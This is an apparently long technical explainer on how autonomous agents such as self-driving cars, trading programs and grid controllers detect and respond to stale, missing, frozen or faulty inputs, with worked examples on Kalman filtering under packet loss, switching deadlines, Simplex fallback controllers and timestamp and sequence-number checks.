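# How autonomous agents should act when their input data goes stale or degrades

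## What stale and degraded inputs are, and what an agent can do about them

An automated system that drives a car, trades on an exchange or balances a power grid runs a loop. It takes in readings, such as a camera image, a published price or the measured flow on a power line, decides what to do from them, and acts. Its action changes the world a little, and the loop starts again without a person checking each pass. An agent in this sense can be as simple as a fixed rule that raises a generator's output when the grid's frequency falls. It can also be a neural network that learned to steer from simulated driving, or a program built around a language model that looks things up, reasons about them in text, and then places an order or changes a setting. Much of the record of real failures comes from conventional automation, because it has been in use for decades. The evidence on learned controllers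 and language-model agents is newer and relies more on experiments.

All autonomous agents act on a picture of the world that is at least slightly out of date. For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 10 metres in half a second. If its latest camera image is half a second old and shows a pedestrian 27 metres ahead, the pedestrian is really 17 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. With a fresh image it would stop two metres short of the pedestrian, but with the old one it is still moving at about 11 metres per second when it reaches them. The camera is working properly, and the image is a sharp and accurate record of the scene half a second earlier.

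### The age of data

*Age of Information*, a survey of research on timely networks (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020), defines age as the present time minus the timestamp of the newest update received, or Δ(t) = t − u(t). Age rises steadily until a newer update arrives and then drops, so its graph over time is a sawtooth. Suppose a meter sends a reading every four seconds over a link that takes one second. Each reading is one second old when it arrives, and the age climbs to five seconds before the next reading resets it. If one message is lost, the age climbs to nine seconds.

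Software often measures something easier, the time since the last message arrived, and that number can mislead badly. If messages have piled up in a queue, they may come in punctually every four seconds while each one describes the world of a minute ago. Yates and colleagues point out that a source which sends updates as fast as it can may cause exactly this backlog, so that sending fewer would leave the receiver better informed. (Sending too few has the obvious opposite problem.)

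Engineers who build large data systems make the same distinction between event time, when something happened, and processing time, when the system processes it. In *The Dataflow Model*, a 2015 paper from Google, Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues stress that the gap between the two keeps changing and that a receiver generally can't tell whether it has all the data for events up to a given moment. For example, if someone watches videos on a phone in the wilderness, the records arrive only when the phone next finds a signal.

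Merging several data streams can leave a system with stale inputs, as US stock prices show. A central processor combines quotes from all the exchanges into one best price. Borrill's *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) explains that this price reflects the quotes that have reached the processor, which are not quite the current quotes at the exchanges. *Price Discovery and the Accuracy of Consolidated Data Feeds* (2018) measures the lag as the processor's timestamp minus the exchange's. The median lag for Bank of America shares in 2017 was 0.75 milliseconds, according to *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026), which rebuilt the sequence of quotes by both clocks. Sometimes the best buying and selling prices coincide, which traders call a locked market. By the processor's clock, 28% of these locks lasted longer than a millisecond, compared with 11% by the exchanges' clocks, so delay produced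 some of the long locks.

Cars have the same trouble when they combine sensors. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the driverless-car company Zoox, shows a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour with a camera image 0.2 seconds old and a current scan from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The car moved nearly three metres after the camera took the image, so the laser points don't line up with the objects in the picture.

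Measuring the age of data also depends on synchronized clocks. The rules for US exchanges allowed a difference of up to 100 microseconds, which matters when the lags are under a millisecond.

### How inputs go bad

An input can degrade in five ways: it can arrive late, go missing, freeze, pick up noise or be wrong. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogue faults of cameras, lidar and radar that include most of the five. Slow processing inside a radar unit produces an outdated list of the objects around the car. Software loses packets or puts frames in the wrong order, and a crashed driver program stops a sensor from transmitting.

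Missing data does the most harm when software treats its absence as information. *ADPerf* (2025) traces one such case in a driving system under test. The overloaded system dropped frames. Its tracking module removes any obstacle it hasn't detected for more than a second, so it deleted obstacles that were still there. When the system detected them again, they had no recorded history, so it predicted their paths poorly and kept replanning, and the car froze.

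A frozen value is an old reading that the system goes on receiving or displaying as if it were current. It's hard to spot because it is plausible, sits within its normal range and may arrive on schedule. Sometimes the freeze is deliberate. IEC (2020), the international standards body for electrical equipment, gives the example of an operator who holds a measurement at its last value before switching off a device's auxiliary supply. Its standard for grid communication, IEC 61850-7-2, requires the device to mark the held value as old data, along with any value that hasn't been updated within a set interval. Without this mark, a frozen reading from a power line looks the same as a reading from a line on which nothing is happening. Partly for this reason, engineers add heartbeats, regular signals that show a source is still running even when its value hasn't changed.

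Noise and errors corrupt the content of data without affecting its timing. An ageing lidar detector adds stray points, and radar echoes off a barrier create a "ghost" vehicle. A grid meter drifts out of calibration or reports a figure that conflicts with those of neighbouring meters. *Quality61850*, a data model from the Dutch association of grid operators, Netbeheer Nederland, includes a "suspect" flag for such conflicting readings.

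The five kinds overlap, and which one an agent faces depends partly on the software between it and the data source. A late message is missing until it arrives. If a program fills a gap with the previous reading without flagging it, it turns a missing value into a frozen one, which is harder to notice. Possenti and colleagues follow the car industry's safety standard in separating permanent, intermittent and transient faults. Duration matters because an agent can often tolerate a brief gap that would be dangerous if it lasted.

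### The possible responses

The least cautious response is to keep using the last value, which is sensible when the quantity changes little during the gap in data. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fallback methods for driving, describes a bounded version for a vehicle that loses radio contact with its pilot. The onboard system keeps following the pilot's last commands and changes them only as much as it must to stay inside a permitted area.

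An agent can also estimate a current value from older or related data. A car can move the other vehicles in its last scan forward at their last known speeds, and a grid control centre can calculate a missing reading from the surrounding ones. How fast these estimates lose accuracy depends on what the agent is tracking. Yates and colleagues note that the error levels off as the data ages for a stable system (one that settles after a disturbance), but grows exponentially for an unstable one.

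Fan and colleagues fed an object detector camera images that were always 100 milliseconds old, alongside current lidar. Its F1 score for pedestrians, which combines the share of real pedestrians it finds with the share of its detections that are real, fell from 28.2% to 6.3%. They then trained a second version with deliberately mistimed data in about one example in eighty, and it scored 26.8% on the same old images. Dropping the camera altogether gave 30.1% for pedestrians, although the score for cyclists was slightly lower than the retrained detector's. Using the old images as if they were fresh was therefore much worse than doing without them. They suggest using old images up to a limit of perhaps 150 milliseconds and dropping the camera beyond that. The result doesn't apply to every sensor, since dropping the lidar reduced detection accuracy far more. The test also measured detection on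 the company's own data, not driving safety.

The next option is to slow down or narrow the range of permitted actions. An agent that can't see part of its surroundings can assume the worst about that part. Some planners for self-driving cars place imaginary obstacles in the area that a failed sensor used to cover, so the car drives as though something were there. The equivalent for a trading program would be to place smaller orders.

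A larger step is to switch to a simpler controller that needs fewer inputs. Zheng and colleagues cite an example in which robots that navigate by camera and motion sensors switch to a fallback controller that uses only the motion sensors when vision fails. The fallback performs worse, but the failed input no longer affects it.

Asking a person depends more on time than the other options do, because a driver has to look up and take in the scene. Driverless cars have no driver to ask, though some companies provide remote assistance from people who answer queries from the car without driving it. The person also needs a source of information other than the one that failed, since an operator watching the same frozen screen can't judge the situation any better than the machine can.

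Last, the agent can stop or withdraw, though even this takes preparation. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency system called Safe Halt. While the normal driving software is healthy, it continually plans an emergency path. If that software fails, Safe Halt follows the stored path and uses a separate set of sensors to detect obstacles along it. Zheng and colleagues cite a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only the car's wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors after a power failure disables all external positioning.

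### Safe states, and why they differ

A fallback, the behaviour a system switches to when its inputs no longer support normal operation, needs to end in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues define this as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". After a fault, a fail-safe system gives up its function and moves into a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps working. Stolte and colleagues use "fail-operational" only for systems that lose no performance. They call systems that keep working with reduced performance "fail-degraded", and give the example of the limp-home mode that lets a car with an engine fault finish its trip slowly. Other engineers use "fail-operational" for both, and this wider sense fits data failures better because an agent that has lost an input rarely performs as well as before.

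These labels only have meaning for particular faults and a particular level of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car steered by two electric motors. If one motor fails and goes slack, that motor has failed safe, but the car's safety depends on the other motor. If the other motor can supply the full steering force alone, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply less than the full force but enough to drive safely, the steering is degraded. If it can't supply even that, the car is in danger even though the first motor failed safe.

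A car's usual fallback is to stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a fallback aims to reach. Stolte and colleagues point out that this state is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be too high. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane is at greater risk than one stopped on the hard shoulder.

A trading program can withdraw by cancelling its orders and sending no more. It still holds its existing positions, and their value keeps changing, so withdrawing limits further damage more than it removes risk. Cancelling orders also requires a working connection to the exchange, which may be what failed.

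A power grid can't stop safely the way a car can pull over, because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment and stopping means a blackout. One battery or power station can often withdraw without harm, but the grid as a whole has to be fail-operational. The practical fallback is to hold the generators near their last settings, or to rely more on controls that measure the grid's frequency locally and need no distant data.

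The time available differs just as much. The cameras and lidar on Zoox's cars each produce a new frame every tenth of a second, so the 150-millisecond limit is about a frame and a half. Trading can be faster still. Borrill reports, from a study of the London Stock Exchange, that races between firms reacting to the same news most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, although an investment fund that trades once a day can use far older prices. Grid balancing is slower. Control signals typically go out to generators every few seconds and new production schedules every few minutes, so data two seconds old may be quite ordinary in a grid control room, though it is useless to a car in traffic. The protective devices that disconnect a faulty line are an exception and act within a fraction of a second.

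### Two ways to be wrong

An agent that doubts its data can err by acting on bad data or by falling back when the data is good. In driving, falling back unnecessarily can mean braking suddenly for a pedestrian who isn't there, which annoys passengers and can cause a collision from behind. In markets, acting on bad data can lose money to other traders. Borrill cites research on British dark pools, which are private trading venues that take their prices from a public exchange. High-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of the trades made there at out-of-date prices.

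The choice between carrying on and falling back depends on the expected loss from each. Let p be the probability that the input is bad, B the loss from acting on bad data and N the loss from a needless fallback, and suppose that a justified fallback causes no loss. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × B, and falling back has an expected loss of (1 − p) × N, so falling back is better whenever p is greater than N / (N + B). If B is 99 times N, the agent should fall back once the probability of bad input exceeds 1 per cent. If B and N are equal, it should fall back only when the input is more likely bad than good. A threshold that suits a car at low speed may suit a grid badly, partly because a needless fallback on a grid can itself cause a large loss.

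The sum leaves out time and the chance that the answer keeps changing. Zheng and colleagues observe that much of the research assumes an agent recognizes a fault instantly, whereas real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so an agent may react late or switch back and forth between normal operation and fallback. Reacting late is the more serious problem, because in some situations, such as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake, no action leads to safety. A fallback that begins after that point fails however well it is designed. Every fallback therefore has a switching deadline, the latest moment at which starting it still leads to a safe state.

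## How long an agent can act on old data before it must switch

When readings stop arriving, an agent can continue with an estimate, which gets worse with each missed reading. How long it can do this depends on how fast the error grows and how large the error can get before the agent's fallback would fail too. Control theorists have worked out both for simple systems, mostly with conventional controllers in mind, and much of the arithmetic can be done by hand.

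### How uncertainty grows between readings

Take a system that a single number x describes, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the system multiplies x by a growth factor a, adds whatever command u the agent sends, and adds a random disturbance with variance q:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + disturbance

Deviations shrink on their own when a is below 1, but when a is above 1 they grow until something corrects them, like the lean of a broomstick balanced on a palm.

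The agent has only an estimate of x. Let P be the variance of its error, meaning the average squared gap between the estimate and the true value. When a reading is missing, the agent can still move its estimate forward one step because it knows a and its own command. The command shifts the true value and the estimate equally, so it doesn't change the gap. The growth factor a multiplies the gap, which multiplies P by a², and the new disturbance adds q. Each missed reading therefore changes P to a²P + q.

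Suppose a is 1.2, q is 1, and P is 1 just after a reading. One missed reading raises P to 2.4, and further misses raise it to 4.5, 7.5 and 11.8. If the agent can tolerate a typical error of 3 (a variance of 9), it can miss three readings in a row but not four. At ten readings a second, it needs a new one within 0.4 seconds of the last.

With the same tolerance, the number of readings an agent can miss is very different for other growth factors. When a is 0.8, P never rises above 2.8 however many readings go missing, so the agent could run without data indefinitely. When a is 1, P rises by q with each missed reading, and the agent can miss eight. Share prices behave roughly like this over short periods, since their uncertainty grows steadily without compounding.

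### The share of readings that must arrive

Real links usually drop some readings and deliver others. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) shows how often readings must arrive to keep an estimate usable. The Kalman filter, the standard method for this kind of estimation, moves the estimate forward at each step and corrects it when a reading arrives, giving the reading more weight when the estimate is poor. Suppose each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. For a one-variable system whose state is multiplied by a factor a above 1 at each step, the expected error variance stays bounded if λ is greater than 1 − 1/a² and grows without limit otherwise.

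For a = 1.2, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31%. The chance of missing n readings in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows, while the variance after n misses grows roughly as a²ⁿ. Long gaps add little to the average variance only if their probability shrinks faster than the variance grows, which requires (1 − λ)a² to be less than 1.

An agent needs readings to arrive at a rate well above the threshold, because its forecast error grows steeply near it. If q is 1 and every reading that arrives is exact, the long-run average variance of the agent's one-step forecast is 1/(1 − (1 − λ)a²). This is 1.2 when 90% of readings arrive, 3.6 at 50%, 16 at 35% and 156 at 31%. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system whose threshold is 36%. When 30% of readings arrived, the error was so large that the estimate was practically useless for control. When 40% arrived, the error was about a thousand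 times smaller.

The formula is exact for one variable. For a system with several variables, *a* is the growth factor of the fastest-growing part, and the formula generally gives only a lower bound on the arrival rate the system needs.

A bounded average is also a weak guarantee, because the error variance can still often exceed the agent's limit. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) studies the probability that the error variance stays below a chosen limit, which is closer to what a designer wants. The agent above can miss three readings in a row but not four. On a link that delivers half its readings, the last four are all missing about 6% of the time, which puts the agent over its limit even though the link is well above the 31% threshold. On a link that delivers 90%, this happens 0.01% of the time.

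The assumption that losses are independent is the most doubtful. Sinopoli and colleagues concede that losses in sensor networks tend to be correlated, and Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analyse a link that alternates between good and bad spells. Bursts do far more damage than scattered losses. If a link drops only 10% of readings overall, but each outage has a 75% chance of lasting one more step, the expected error is unbounded. This is because the error variance grows by a factor of 1.44 per step during an outage, and 0.75 × 1.44 is 1.08, which is above 1. Independent losses at the same 10% rate would barely matter. For an unstable system, the important quantity is how quickly the link recovers, which can't be inferred from the average loss rate.

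The filter also depends on an accurate record of which readings arrived. A simpler filter that gives every reading the same weight needs more data. In the system with the 36% threshold, the usual choice of weight raises the requirement to about 45%. A frozen value does worse damage because the filter treats each repeat as a fresh reading, so its calculated variance stays small while the real error compounds.

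### Holding the last command or sending none

*To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two simplest policies for a controller whose commands travel to a motor or valve over an unreliable link. Under the "hold" policy, the device repeats the last command it received, and under the "zero" policy, it applies no correction until a new command arrives. The paper studies lost commands, but an agent that has lost its readings and has no good way to predict faces much the same choice.

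In one-variable systems, both policies can keep the system stable up to the same loss rate, 1/a², which is 69% for a = 1.2 (equivalent to the 31% arrival threshold). They perform differently below that rate. Schenato measures performance by adding up the squared deviations of the system and, with a chosen weight, the squared size of the commands, so a lower total is better. The table shows the totals from his equations for a = 1.2, with the system starting one unit away from its target.

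| Commands lost | Free commands: zero | Free commands: hold | Costly commands: zero | Costly commands: hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 21 | 18 |
| 65% | 16 | 96 | 86 | 148 |

"Costly" here means that a squared unit of command counts ten times as much as a squared unit of deviation.

When large commands carry no penalty, the zero policy always performs better than the hold policy. The best controller then removes the whole deviation with one large correction. With x at 1, for example, it sends −1.2 and x goes to 0. If the next command is lost, the zero policy leaves x at 0, apart from any disturbance. The hold policy applies −1.2 again and pushes x to −1.2, and a further loss pushes it to −2.6. A controller that uses the hold policy therefore has to make smaller corrections from the start. At a 50% loss rate, its best correction is less than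 a third as large.

When the objective heavily penalizes large commands, the best controller makes small corrections that change slowly, so the last command is usually close to the right one. At moderate loss rates, holding that command therefore works better than applying zero. Close to the critical rate, long runs of losses make holding overshoot again, so applying zero works better.

When its data goes stale halfway round a long bend, a car should briefly hold its steering angle, because straightening the wheel would take it off the road. It should not do so in the middle of a swerve, when the right steering angle is changing quickly. A rule for holding the last command should therefore have a time limit that depends on how fast the right command is changing, and perhaps return the command gradually to neutral after that.

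Schenato also mentions a more capable scheme, in which each message contains a short sequence of future commands and the device uses the next one whenever a message fails to arrive. This needs more computing and bandwidth, and the quality of the stored commands depends on the accuracy of the forecast used to compute them.

### Known delays and random ones

A constant delay of known length is much easier to handle than random loss. If every reading is exactly three steps old, the agent can estimate the present state from the reading and the three commands it has sent since. With a = 1.2, q = 1 and exact readings, the variance of that estimate is always 4.5, so the designer can measure it in advance and build in a margin. Under random loss the variance has no upper limit, because a longer gap is always possible.

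The same idea works for agents that learn by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. Researchers usually model such an agent's task as a Markov decision process, in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A delay breaks this, because the agent sees only an old state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) gives the standard repair. If the delay is Δ steps, the designer defines a new state made up of the last observed state and the last Δ actions:

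(s(t−Δ), a(t−Δ), …, a(t−1))

Here a stands for actions, which matter because they have already started to change the world in ways the agent can't yet observe. With a delay of three steps, a lane-keeping agent would receive its last known position and its last three steering commands. The rewritten problem is an ordinary Markov decision process whose best policy is also the best policy for the delayed problem, so standard learning algorithms work on it unchanged.

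If the agent's state includes the actions it has taken since its last observation, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible actions and a delay of four steps, there are 625 action histories for every observed state. With ten steps, there are nearly ten million. Neural networks don't need a separate entry for each history, but they still have to learn from a far larger space.

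Random delays are harder to handle than constant ones. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) notes that most earlier methods assume a constant delay, and that few handle observations that arrive out of order. One solution is to make the delay constant. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) does this by sending commands ahead of time, so that each takes effect after a fixed delay of h steps, as long as the real delay never exceeds h. When the real delay is shorter than h, the agent acts on older data than necessary, but the constant delay lets it solve the problem properly.

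If the delay exceeds h, the properties of a constant delay no longer hold, and neither does anything proved from them. Choosing h is therefore difficult, because a large bound makes the agent slow all the time, while a small one fails during the long delays it is meant to handle. A designer can still use h to decide when to start a fallback, since data older than h puts the agent outside the conditions it learned in.

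### The switching deadline

How long an agent can act on old data depends on the time and space its fallback needs, as well as on how much error it can tolerate. A car, for example, must start braking while it still has enough clear road to stop.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is speed and b is braking, so it needs 400/10 = 40 metres. If its last good image showed 70 metres of clear road, it has 30 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.5 seconds. The general formula, with D for the distance of clear road, is:

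deadline = (D − v²/2b) / v

Each new image that shows clear road resets the deadline. If the images stop, the car can continue at full speed for at most 1.5 seconds before it must start braking.

The 1.5 seconds run from the moment the camera captured the image, so if the image took 0.2 seconds to reach the planning software, 1.3 seconds remain when it arrives. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to engage, 1.0 second remains. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, and the deadline falls to under 0.2 seconds after capture. Reducing speed extends the deadline more than proportionally. At 15 metres per second on a dry road, a quarter slower, the same 70 metres would give about 3.2 seconds, more than twice as long. The agent therefore has good reason to slow down as soon as its data becomes doubtful, well before it decides whether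 to stop.

The largest assumption is that nothing enters the road after the last image. Suppose instead that a cyclist just beyond the 70 metres could be coming towards the car at 5 metres per second. The car takes 4 seconds to stop once it brakes. If it waits T seconds before braking, it travels 20T + 40 metres before stopping, and the cyclist travels 5(T + 4) metres in that time. The total must not exceed 70 metres, so T is at most 0.4 seconds. If the cyclist could be moving at 7.5 metres per second, the car would have to brake as soon as it lost its view.

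If a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car could reach the lane in 2 seconds, an autonomous car can count on a clear lane for only 2 seconds after its last image, however far ahead that image showed. A car at 20 metres per second takes 4 seconds to stop, so even if it braked immediately, it would still be moving at 10 metres per second when the 2 seconds ran out. At 8 metres per second (29 km/h) it could stop in 1.6 seconds, so it could wait up to 0.4 seconds before braking.

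So on a street with parked cars, no switching deadline exists at 72 km/h unless the designer assumes something about pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues note that several methods for verifying a safe stop in advance depend on other road users behaving as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. That assumption may well be reasonable, but if road users behave differently, the stop is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

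Other sectors, such as trading, have the same kind of deadline. Suppose a share's price has a standard deviation of one cent over a second, and its variance grows in proportion to time. A trading program that holds the shares accepts a price error of 10 cents at two standard deviations. The standard deviation reaches 5 cents after 25 seconds, so if selling the position takes 10 seconds, the program must start to sell within 15 seconds of the last good price. This deadline depends most on the assumption that the price doesn't jump, and sudden news can make it jump.

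### A simple controller in reserve

A deadline is useful only if something dependable takes over when it passes. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using simplicity to control complexity*. The paper argues that reliability comes more from a simple, dependable core that handles the critical functions than from having many different components. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified, and a rule that decides which of them is in charge.

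Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares the rule to sorting a list. A program can quickly check whether a list is in order, so it can try an untested fast method first and use a slow, proven one if the result is wrong or late. A program usually can't check a control command this way, since there may be no known correct answer. But it can predict where the command would take the system and check whether the simple controller could still control the system from there. If the simple controller might fail, the program rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without knowing that it is correct. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

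The simple controller's recoverable set is the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe. In the braking example, this set contains every combination of speed and clear distance where the distance is at least v²/2b. For the one-variable system with a = 1.2, suppose the simple controller can correct the state by at most 1 unit per step. A deviation of 5 grows by 1 unit per step, which the controller can just cancel. A larger deviation grows by more than the controller can correct, so the recoverable set runs from −5 to 5.

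The switching deadline is the last moment before the system could leave the recoverable set. If x is 3, the agent sends no commands and there are no disturbances, the deviation grows to 3.6, 4.3 and then 5.2, which is outside the set, so the simple controller must take over within two steps. If the estimate of 3 could be wrong by 1, the true value might be 4, which grows to 4.8 and then 5.8, leaving only one step. With old data, the switching rule therefore has to test every state the system might be in. The range of possible states widens with each missed reading, and the deadline arrives when it reaches the boundary of the recoverable set.

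More recent work states the aim as a guarantee of reaching a safe end state in finite time. In the definition Zheng and colleagues give, a fail-safe policy is valid if there is a finite step K such that:

- the system stays in the safe set at every step up to K
- from step K onwards, it stays in a minimal-risk set, such as being stopped in an acceptable place

For the car above, K would correspond to 4 seconds of braking. The definition requires only that K be finite, but a designer needs a specific value because the last image covers a limited stretch of road.

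Zheng and colleagues also define an "inevitable failure set", the states from which no permitted action avoids failure. A car that can only brake is already in this set if it is travelling at 20 metres per second with 35 metres of clear road ahead.

Working out a recoverable set in advance can be very hard for a realistic machine, so some designs check a specific escape plan while the system is running. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace advance verification of the fallback controller, so the fallback can be a neural network or another complex method. If a new plan doesn't pass in time, the system follows the last one that did. A stored plan works fairly well when data is lost, because the agent can begin it without new readings. However, the check used older data, so the plan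 goes stale too.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the equations that describe the machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with a small wheeled robot built for urban deliveries, which had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The robot's switching rule predicted where each command would lead, and handed control to a verified path-following controller if the predicted state lay outside the recoverable set. The researchers tested the rule by making the main controller faulty, for example by reversing its steering.

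The first simulation used the same equations as the safety proof. Looking one 0.05-second step ahead was enough, and across four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres.

A more realistic simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise. With one step of look-ahead, the robot now drifted up to 3.3 metres, and with five it still exceeded the 1-metre limit. Ten steps kept it within the limit, and ten was chosen as the best setting. On the real robot, one step allowed deviations of up to 11.4 metres. Ten steps also failed, with deviations of up to 1.11 metres, but only when the robot switched between two fallback controllers. Fifteen steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept deviations below 0.69 metres in every configuration.

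The theoretical margin was too small by a factor of up to fifteen, and the realistic simulation also underestimated the margin needed. Jäger and colleagues injected only 5 to 10 faults per configuration on the real robot and found the fifteen-step margin by trial. They suggest adding slip and actuator delay to the equations so that the margin can be derived by proof. The faults were in the controller, while the positioning data kept arriving, so a robot with stale positions would presumably need an even larger margin.

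With a larger margin, the fallback more often takes over when the main controller could have coped. A more accurate recoverable set can avoid some of these takeovers. Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate set for each range of path curvature, which took over an hour and a half of computing per controller, and the robot then combined only the sets that applied to the path ahead. The combined set was larger than a single set covering every possible bend, so the main controller could stay in charge for longer. In three runs on an urban track with a learned controller and twelve steps of look-ahead, the fallback took over about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

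Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure may also change the system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a version with a more robust fallback. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that supervise learned controllers. If neither the controller nor its supervisor has a model of ice, both can fail on an icy road.

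### When the fallback reads the same sensors

Simplex was designed for software faults, and its usual proofs assume good measurements. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, makes this assumption explicit. It describes a safety layer for cars that uses a simple, verifiable lidar method to detect obstacles a neural network has missed, and then brakes. The paper assumes that all sensors give "correct and timely measurements" and that all obstacles stand still, though its guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car. It leaves sensor failures to other methods. These limits are reasonable for a paper about faulty neural networks, but they exclude most of what can happen to an agent with stale data, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

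One of its theorems shows that a safety layer can become less reliable when it shares an input with the component it backs up. Suppose the neural network's obstacle detector depends on an earlier processing step. In the original design, a fault in that step may corrupt the detector, but the safety layer works separately and still catches the missed obstacle. If the safety layer also uses that step's output, and both the step and the detector have failed, the chance of an unsafe result rises from zero to f₁ × f₃, where f₁ is the chance that the detector's fault reaches the planner and f₃ is the chance that the earlier fault corrupts the safety layer. If both are 50%, a quarter of such failures lead to an unsafe result, compared with none in the original design.

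The theorem is about outputs of the learned software, but the same reasoning applies to a shared sensor. If one lidar feeds both layers and its scan is half a second old, the simple detector correctly describes the scene as it was half a second ago. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore argues that a safety case for a Simplex system has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication and timing. The safety case must also show that the system detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can maintain the safe set.

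A fallback that needs none of the failed inputs can work for a car but not for an unstable system. The blind stop, which uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors, works because braking brings the car's speed to zero whatever its exact position, and a stopped car stays where it is. In an unstable system with a = 1.2, if two possible values of x are 1 apart, the gap between them grows by 20% per step and reaches 6.2 after ten steps, because without new readings the agent must send the same commands in both cases. No such sequence of commands can bring both values back to the target. The fallback for an unstable system therefore needs at least one working measurement, and a recoverable set calculated on the assumption of good data is wrong.

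Detecting the failure also uses up part of the time before the deadline. The car with 1.5 seconds to spare might wait a full second without a new image before it declares the camera lost, to avoid braking for every brief gap. That leaves half a second to start braking. If the camera has frozen and keeps sending the same image on schedule, this timeout never triggers, and the car passes its deadline without braking.

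## How an agent can tell that an input has gone bad

No single check catches every kind of bad input, so engineers run several together. Some test only the timing and numbering of messages, others test the values, and the most demanding compare a value with a second source or a prediction. Grid operators and exchanges use most of these checks in conventional automation. The methods learned perception systems use to check their own inputs are newer and so far much less reliable.

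### Timestamps and clocks

The most direct check is to calculate a value's age from its timestamp and reject the value if it is too old. This catches late data, including backlogged data that arrives at regular intervals. It also catches a frozen value, as long as the value keeps its original timestamp. The check fails if a program along the way replaces the timestamp with its own.

The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, gives each value two timestamps. The source records when the value last changed, and servers that pass the value on must not change that timestamp. Each server adds the time it received the value or last had reason to consider it accurate.

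A calculated age is accurate only if the source's clock and the receiver's clock agree. If the source's clock is two seconds ahead, a reading that is three seconds old appears to be one second old. If the source's clock is behind, readings appear older than they are, and the receiver can throw away good data. A timestamp in the future proves that one of the clocks is wrong, but a source clock that is ahead produces one only when its error is larger than the reading's true age.

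Official clocks fail too. In December 2025 an atomic time source failed at a US government site in Maryland, and the time on the affected servers jumped by about 10 milliseconds, Tom's Hardware reported in *NIST warns of potential inaccuracies on Boulder time servers after power failure*. An error of that size hardly matters to a grid control room, but it is 100 times what the rules for US exchanges allowed. The usual protection is to compare several independent time sources.

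A clock fault can disable a control system as well as distort the ages of its data. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a North American grid control centre that left a failed GPS clock in place, which created a single point of failure. When staff replaced the clock, the settings for distributing the time between computers were wrong, and the centre lost its ability to monitor and control the grid.

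### Sequence numbers, silence and heartbeats

An agent can use sequence numbers to detect messages that never arrived. Nasdaq's *MoldUDP64 Protocol Specification* describes how the exchange sends market data to many listeners at once, with every message numbered. If one packet ends with message 1,005 and the next begins with 1,009, the receiver has lost three messages and can ask a separate server to send them again. The receiver can also use the numbers to detect duplicates and messages in the wrong order. It can't use them to detect a wrong price or a delay, because a stream that is an hour behind can still be numbered correctly.

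A receiver can detect a gap in the message sequence only when a later message arrives. If message 1,006 is lost and the market sends nothing more for ten minutes, the receiver uses an outdated price during that time.

The problem is worse with sources that report only changes, because a lack of messages can mean either that nothing has changed or that the source or its link has failed. The OPC Foundation's standard gives the example of a device that checks a reading every half second and last sent a value, 1.234, three minutes ago. As long as the connection is good, the server treats the lack of messages as no change and updates its own timestamp every half second. If the device is working, the value is accurate even though its source timestamp is three minutes old. If the device has failed in a way the server can't detect, the value stays at 1.234 and the server's timestamp makes it look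 current.

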